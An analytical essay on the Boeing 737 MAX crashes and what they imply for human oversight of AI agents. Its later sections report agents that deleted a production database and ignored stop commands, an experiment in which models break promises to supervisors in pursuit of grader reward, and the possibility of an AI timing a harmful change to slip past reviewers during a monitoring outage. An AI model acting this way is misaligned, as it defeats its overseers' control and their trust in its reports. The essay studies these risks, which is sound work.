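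Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB) reconstructed the flight in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). Shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. Tests by the sensor's manufacturer pointed to an impact, most likely with a bird. The stick shaker started, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot, succeeding on the third. The autopilot was following a falsely high minimum speed, so it lowered the nose to accelerate. The autopilot disconnected after 33 seconds.

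When the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain pulled back with more than 90 pounds of force but used his trim switch only briefly. MCAS activated again, and this time he trimmed for nine seconds, which canceled the second movement but not the first. The crew then used the cutout switches, and a third MCAS command had no effect.

The pilots had stopped MCAS within a minute of its first activation, as the new instructions required. But the stabilizer was still at 2.3 units, and the captain had to pull with about 80 pounds of force to stay level. The cutout switches had disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, so they could move the stabilizer only with the hand wheel. The engines were still at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft accelerated past its limit of 340 knots. According to the BEA, high speed and insufficient trim together made the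 forces on both the column and the hand wheel unmanageable.

The earlier Lion Air crew had countered the nose-down movements before disconnecting the motor, so they had less to correct by hand. The FAA noted that pilots could use electric trim first but did not make it a step in the procedure.

About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up inputs from the electric trim, so the pilots had probably reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time and moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. The aircraft dived into a field at about 500 knots, killing everyone on board.

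### Boeing's assumption about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. It rated this hazard in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the rating determined how much protection the design needed. The rating in effect relied on pilots responding correctly within seconds. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that they would readily recognize the unwanted trim, act immediately to relieve the force on the column, and follow the memorized procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the trim continued.

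To check this, Boeing moved the stabilizer in a simulator at the rate and for as long as MCAS would have, and observed how pilots responded. It did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement, so the pilots had no stick shaker and no disagreeing speed or altitude readings to deal with. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots' responses. It asked the FAA to have other manufacturers review their safety assessments, because the same guidance applied to them.

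None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely, which is strong evidence against relying on pilots to respond immediately. The evidence that the alerts caused the crews to respond differently is less direct, because the NTSB drew on preliminary accident reports and on earlier research in which competing alerts narrowed pilots' attention and delayed their responses. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said at the report's release that it did not analyze the pilots' actions.

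*The Skill Assumption* (van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) offers a more specific explanation. It assumes that the pilots knew the steps of the runaway-stabilizer checklist and examines why nothing prompted them to start it. It uses the engineer Jens Rasmussen's scheme, in which people act through practiced skill, through familiar rules, or through slow reasoning when neither is available. A memorized checklist is a rule, and a person has to recognize the sign that calls for it before applying it. Recognizing that sign quickly is a skill that takes practice.

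The checklist described a runaway stabilizer as uncommanded movement that "occurs continuously". That fits a traditional runaway, in which a switch or relay sticks and the stabilizer keeps moving in the direction the pilot had chosen. MCAS moved it in bursts, against the pilot's trim, and stopped when the pilot used the trim switches. 737 pilots were also used to uncommanded movement, because the speed trim system moves the stabilizer for several seconds at a time in normal manual flight. The pilots therefore had to work out what was wrong while they dealt with the other alerts. On the earlier Lion Air flight, a third pilot in the observer's seat noticed the trim and told the crew to use the cutout switches. Van Paassen and colleagues suggest he could do this because he was not busy flying.

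They did not test this on pilots, but it fits the Lion Air flights well. It fits the Ethiopian flight less well because that crew reached the switches fairly quickly. The FAA's description may have given them the sign that the Lion Air pilots lacked, but it did not give them practice in recovering the aircraft.

### "Wrong, strong and silent"

In *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, and Woods, the co-founder of cognitive systems engineering, treat the crashes as examples of a general hazard. An automatic system acts on a model of the world built from its inputs, and it cannot detect whether that model matches the real world. Dekker and Woods trace this idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1950 about literal-minded machines. In the MAX crashes, pushing the nose down would have been right if the angle of attack had been too high, as it was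 in MCAS's model, but the aircraft was flying at a normal angle.

"Strong" refers to authority. MCAS could move the stabilizer without the pilots' approval and do it again after they had reversed it. Boeing, rather than the pilots, had given it this authority. "Silent" refers to poor observability. Before the first crash, the pilots did not know that MCAS existed, and nothing in the cockpit identified it as the cause of the movement. The alert that warns pilots when the angle-of-attack sensors disagree did not work on about 80 percent of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the first crash, but the FAA did not.

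Dekker and Woods add that this kind of automation is often hard to direct. The Ethiopian pilots could shut off MCAS only by also shutting off their own electric trim, and when they needed the trim and turned it back on, MCAS came back on too.

Dekker and Woods overstate the strength of MCAS in places. They write that it moved the stabilizer faster than pilots could counter with their switches. MCAS did move the stabilizer somewhat faster than the switches did, but pilots could use the switches to interrupt it at any time, and the Lion Air captain countered it for more than five minutes. Dekker and Woods also attribute the failure of the hand wheel to the speed of an MCAS-commanded dive. The BEA's account gives takeoff thrust a larger role, and the aircraft was close to level when the crew disconnected the motor. MCAS's persistence and the work it made for already busy pilots explain the crashes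 better than its strength does.

Dekker and Woods's most useful argument is that drawing a system's boundary too narrowly makes automation look more reliable than it is, because a sensor failure counts as a failure of something else, and leads designers to neglect the person who has to step in. Boeing's engineers counted the control software as MCAS and treated the sensors, the alerts and the pilots' means of supervising it as separate. Boeing's simulator test likewise reproduced the stabilizer movement but left out the sensor failure and all its other effects in the cockpit. By the engineers' definition MCAS worked, and many people did say that the automation had not failed. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, quotes two software safety specialists who wrote that the software had implemented its requirements correctly and that the requirements were at fault. Appicharla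 objects that they leave out the human and organizational causes.

### Design error or general hazard?

The crashes can also be explained as an ordinary engineering mistake. Designers of critical aircraft systems normally use more than one sensor, but MCAS relied on one. The two sensors' readings differed by about 20 degrees on both Lion Air flights and by up to 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so even a crude comparison would have caught the fault. The danger was also foreseeable. In 2015 a Boeing engineer acting on the FAA's behalf asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and Boeing's test pilots dismissed the concern.

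Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods could have fixed the sensor problem. They object to stopping there, because engineers then treat each accident as a separate flaw with its own repair, while similar failures recur in fields such as drug infusion and stock trading. A second sensor protects against one kind of bad input, but designers cannot foresee every way a machine's model might be wrong. Dekker and Woods want companies to treat misbehavior by high-authority automation as a leading risk in their analysis and testing, and to design ways for people to notice and redirect it. Their paper illustrates the hazard but does not show how often such mismatches occur or how many accidents their methods would prevent.

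The official investigators disagreed about the pilots' role. The Ethiopian report, as quoted by Flightradar24, named repeated MCAS activation as the probable cause, and the BEA noted that all of the report's contributing factors also concerned MCAS. The BEA and the NTSB published separate comments, accepting the role of MCAS but arguing that the report did not cover the crew's performance adequately. The BEA criticized the pilots for not applying the stall and unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS first activated, for using too little electric trim, and for not reducing thrust. It also cited poor cockpit coordination. The first officer, who had about 300 hours of flying, appeared overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started.

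In simulator sessions, crews told investigators that they would instinctively trim until the force on the column was gone. That suggests the captain could have done more, but people in a simulator know they are taking part in a test. Dekker and Woods similarly argue that analysts who know how a flight ended can usually find a way the crew could have escaped, and may conclude that the accident holds no wider lesson. The crew had to find that escape under time pressure, with conflicting information and too much to do.

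This is a good reply to anyone who blames only the pilots, but the BEA wanted the report to explain the crew's behavior through their training, their experience and the way the airline taught new procedures. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* also complains that the report hardly explains why the crew was not better prepared after the Lion Air crash. Cognitive systems engineers would ask the same questions. If the BEA is right, the Ethiopian investigation was also too narrow, because it concentrated on the aircraft and neglected how the airline had prepared its pilots.

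### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months. Boeing says the redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that the pilots can't counteract it with the control column. Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training.

Comparing the two sensors would by itself have prevented both crashes, which supports the view that this was an ordinary design error. But two sensors can agree and both be wrong, as happened with blocked sensors on an Airbus A320 in 2008. The other two software changes protect against that case by limiting MCAS's authority. Because Boeing corrected more than the bad input, the redesign supports Dekker and Woods on this point.

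It gives less support to their preferred remedy, making automation easier to supervise. The new manuals and training help with that, but the software changes mainly make supervision less critical, because pilots no longer have to diagnose a single mistaken activation within seconds. These changes are ordinary engineering, and they are probably a more dependable safeguard than a better-informed pilot.

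The changes to MCAS do not by themselves address the other effects of a failed sensor, such as a false stall warning and conflicting airspeed readings. For those effects, the NTSB had recommended that the FAA develop standards for cockpit tools that show pilots which problem to deal with first.

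## How the crashes are used in arguments about supervising AI, and where the comparison fails

Companies and lawmakers often propose guarding against an AI system's mistakes with a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what the system does. Critics have cited the crashes as evidence against this idea for years. In 2017, Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* discussed three cases chosen by defense analyst Paul Scharre: Air France 447, the Tesla crash at Williston, and the Patriot missile batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003. In each case, people had to step in after long periods with little to do. Scharre said that a complacent or inattentive supervisor provides only "the illusion of human judgment".

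Some writers cite the same crashes for other reasons. The engineer Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, opens her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* with the Williston death, but argues that automation moves human error from drivers to programmers. Coding errors can stay hidden until an accident, and AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, so Cummings wants regulators to limit its use. Her argument is about software and regulation and does not show that supervisors are a weak safeguard.

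In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET policy brief, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias as relying too much on an automated system and look for its causes in users, technical design and organizations. Tesla's Autopilot is their example for users, and Air France 447 and the 737 MAX are their examples for design. For organizations, they compare how the US Army ran the Patriot with how the Navy ran Aegis, a similar air defense system. They conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents, and they recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design and regular reviews of policy.

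The crashes do not fit these categories neatly. The NTSB blamed the Williston crash partly on Autopilot's design, so it is not only a case about users. Automation bias also describes the aircraft crashes poorly, because the MAX pilots tried to counteract MCAS and the crew of flight 447 did not act on a correct stall warning. The brief's Aegis example involves too little trust in automation. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had correctly identified the Iranian airliner that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. Telling supervisors to be more skeptical is therefore not a general remedy.

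*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the claim to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves. It relies on Bainbridge, later research into operators who lose track of a process they no longer control, and recent studies of AI users, rather than on any particular crash. The paper uses the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to sum up three problems. Agents produce plans and actions faster than people can review them, they ask for approval so often that users stop reading the requests, and users who leave the work to an agent get less practice at it.

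That slogan goes further than the evidence cited for it. Much of that evidence concerns people who let AI do their work, and it suggests that skills fade because people stop doing a task, not because they review the AI's work. If so, regular practice might prevent the loss, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's.

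If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that tired reviewers will accept. This possibility has no parallel in the crashes, because automation like the A330's did not learn from pilots' approvals.

### Two readings of MCAS

Other writers use the MAX crashes in debates about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. In 2019 a contributor to an online forum presented MCAS as a failure of corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to accept correction or shutdown. MCAS activated again after the pilots had trimmed the nose up, whereas cruise control switches off when the driver brakes.

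The contributor admitted that applying the term "corrigibility" to MCAS was a stretch. Corrigibility usually concerns an AI system's developers rather than its operators, and MCAS would not have resisted a software update. It followed its program and had no goal that gave it a reason to resist the pilots. Poor directability describes the problem better. The post also describes a hypothetical system whose security checks reject any update that would change its behavior, which would be a much closer match.

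A 2026 forum post uses MCAS to make nearly the opposite point, calling it an aligned system that killed people. Its author counts a system as aligned if it is genuinely trying to do what people want, and as safe if it hurts nobody. MCAS lowered the nose to prevent a stall, as its designers intended, and the crashes happened because the sensor reading was false. The author concludes that alignment alone will not make AI safe, and answers three objections:

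- MCAS was not AI. The author replies that engineers could have built the same function with a neural network.
- The designers would have wanted MCAS to ignore false data, so it was not aligned. The author replies that this turns "trying to do what people want" into "doing what people want", which is closer to the definition of safety.
- The aircraft as a whole, including its sensors, was not aligned. The author agrees, but maintains that MCAS itself was, and that an aligned AI inside a badly designed system can still do harm.

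The post treats MCAS as separate from its sensors and crew, which is the kind of narrow boundary that Dekker and Woods criticize. Even within that boundary, MCAS was flawed, because its own logic relied on one sensor and issued repeated commands. The post also describes the false reading as particularly unlikely, although a Boeing engineer had asked about that kind of failure in 2015.

The distinction between good intentions and good results is sound, but it follows from the author's definitions and does not depend on the MAX crashes. MCAS had no intentions, good or bad, so one writer could use it as an example of misalignment and another as an example of alignment.

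### How AI agents differ from vehicles

A person supervising an AI agent can often pause it halfway through a task and take an hour to read what it has done, whereas pilots cannot stop an aircraft in the air while they work out what is wrong. This favors human supervision of AI, since the supervisor need not be under the time pressure that the crews and drivers faced.

Pausing an AI agent helps only if the pause works and comes before the damage. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving systems that ranged from chatbots to agents that worked largely alone. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an agent began deleting a Meta employee's email and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. More than 200 messages were gone by the time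 she reached her computer and ended the process. Whether the ability to pause gives agents an advantage over aircraft therefore depends on whether the people who set them up make them wait for approval before doing anything irreversible.

Errors in an agent's work can also be much harder to notice than a stall or a car leaving its lane. An agent may write a program, a report or a legal argument, and there is often no single correct version to compare it with. Wang and colleagues found 152 incidents in which nobody noticed an error before it affected later steps or other people. In one, a coding agent reversed the logic of a login check, which then blocked the people it should have admitted. More than 170 applications were released with the flaw. The difficulty of noticing such errors makes AI harder to supervise than a vehicle, although reviewers can examine a finished program more than once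 and ask a colleague to do the same.

Most people who use AI agents have nothing like a pilot's training. Supervision sometimes failed even with professional crews, and it will probably fail more often with untrained users, so the aircraft crashes may understate the problem in this respect. Tesla's customers are a closer comparison. Wang and colleagues use the Williston crash to show how months of good performance can lead people to stop supervising a system. But only five of their 54 incidents of unhealthy dependence involved systems working largely alone, so there is little direct evidence yet that users of AI agents follow the same pattern.

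Another difference is what the machine can learn about its supervisors. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, often automated, scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model comes to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its developers want. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents stating either that the grader rewards finishing the task or that it rewards honesty.

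Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The late version's behavior depended much more than the early version's on what the grader was described as rewarding.

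MCAS responded to the same readings in the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, so a realistic simulation of the sensor failure would have revealed how it behaved. A model that adjusts its behavior to its grader may do well in a test and behave differently when it believes that nobody is grading it. The experiment used planted beliefs and model versions without safety training, so it does not show how often released models act this way. But it suggests a worse problem for supervisors than any the crashes posed, because good behavior under observation becomes weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere.

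Finally, investigators could explain the crashes because the vehicles had recorded them and agencies such as the BEA and the NTSB existed to study them. No comparable agency exists for AI agents. Wang and colleagues worked from two public databases that draw on media reports. Neither database records how independently an agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could have undone the result. Many agents do log their actions, and these logs could serve as flight recorders if companies kept them and let outsiders examine them. Until then, organizations will find it hard to learn from one another's failures. Writers on AI return so often to a handful of crashes partly because those crashes are far better documented than most AI incidents.

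### Skill loss and a model of it

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) collects evidence on whether people lose the skills they leave to machines. In one simulator study, airline pilots who relied on automation had kept more of their ability to handle the controls than of the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In another study, of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent practice was a stronger predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precision approach by hand. Both findings fit Bainbridge's argument, but the pilots in the second study who practiced more may also have differed in other ways.

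A medical study measured more directly how people perform without AI after working with it. After several centers introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, which are bowel growths that can become cancerous, doctors working without the AI found them in 22.4 percent of colonoscopies, down from 28.4 percent. The doctors may have lost skill, but because the study was observational, they may also have made less effort without the AI or seen different patients. Gan and Gan propose introducing a tool to teams in random order and testing each team without it at intervals, which would better separate these explanations.

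They also built a mathematical model to show how a better automated checker could leave people worse at finding errors when it fails. The model's numbers come from a simulation, not from a real workplace. An organization uses people and a checker to find errors, and it accepts false alarms on 5 percent of sound work. The evidence available for telling faulty work from sound work adds up as follows:

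d′² = 0.25 + K + C

Here d′ measures how well the organization can tell the two apart, 0.25 is what people without special training contribute, K is the skill they gain from practice and training, and C is what the checker contributes, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The chance of catching an error is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent limit on false alarms.

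| | Weaker checker | Stronger checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's contribution, C | 2.25 | 16 |
| Human skill the organization keeps, K | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| d′ while the checker works | 2.76 | 4.09 |
| Errors caught while it works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| d′ when it first fails | 2.32 | 0.85 |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

The result depends on how much skill the organization chooses to pay for. With the stronger checker, extra human skill prevents so few errors in normal operation that routine practice is no longer worth its cost. The organization stops it, even though it bears the full cost of every missed error and foresees the loss of skill. When the checker fails, the organization starts retraining immediately, and after ten periods the gap between the two organizations has shrunk from more than 50 percentage points to about six.

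The stronger checker is still better on average. Over a long run that includes failures, an organization using it misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15 percent for one using the weaker checker. An organization that wants protection during failures has to set a minimum level of skill and pay to maintain it. In the model, keeping enough skill to catch at least half of all errors during a failure raises the cost of using the stronger checker by about 15 percent. Some regulators already require regular practice. US reactor operators, for example, must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their active status.

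The model applies to failures that people notice, such as the autopilot disconnecting on flight 447. It does not cover a silent failure like the one in Tempe or a supervisor who has stopped paying attention. It also assumes that errors are no more common while the checker is down. But an AI system trying to get a harmful change past its reviewers could wait for the start of an outage, when people in the second organization would miss 78.5 percent of errors.

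### Safe flights and driverless cars

The crashes are a selected sample. They are cases in which supervision failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. Estimating that would also require counting the cases in which it worked, including those of the thirteen A330 and A340 crews who kept control after losing their speed readings, and the Lion Air crew who landed safely the night before flight 610. The crashes also come from a period in which automated flying was very safe, and Kahn and colleagues themselves write that automation has made flying safer overall.

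This is a good objection to anyone who infers from the crashes that human supervision usually fails. It is weaker against the explanations of how supervision fails, because they rest on recorder data and do not depend on a failure rate. Supporters of human oversight also cannot assume that aviation's safety record would carry over to AI agents. Airlines achieved that record with trained crews, backup systems and independent investigators, and much of that is missing where people use AI agents.

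The other objection is that if people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, the remedy may be to make the machine good enough to work without them. Driverless cars provide the best evidence for this. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published an independent study of Waymo's cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police.

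The study covered 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles (Carrier Management, 2026). Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Injury crashes were 81 percent lower, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The reduction in all reportable crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was slightly higher than for human drivers, based on a small sample. The researchers could not calculate rates for other companies because they had mileage only for Waymo.

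Waymo's own figures are more recent. The company's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that in September the company said its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its reported 82 percent reduction is very close to the independent figure of 81 percent.

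These results count against Cummings's 2023 warning that self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, and they rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often. Cummings was right, however, that driverless cars still depend on people. Programmers still make mistakes, and companies run remote centers to deal with cars that get stuck.

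The studies also compare driverless cars with ordinary drivers, not with the same cars under supervision. They show that automation without a supervisor can be safer than a human driver, but not that a supervisor would have made it less safe. The result is hard to extend to AI agents. Waymo's cars do one kind of task in a limited set of cities, most serious errors end in a visible crash, and researchers can count crashes per mile. A company that stopped reviewing an AI agent's work would often have no comparable count and might not notice that errors had increased.
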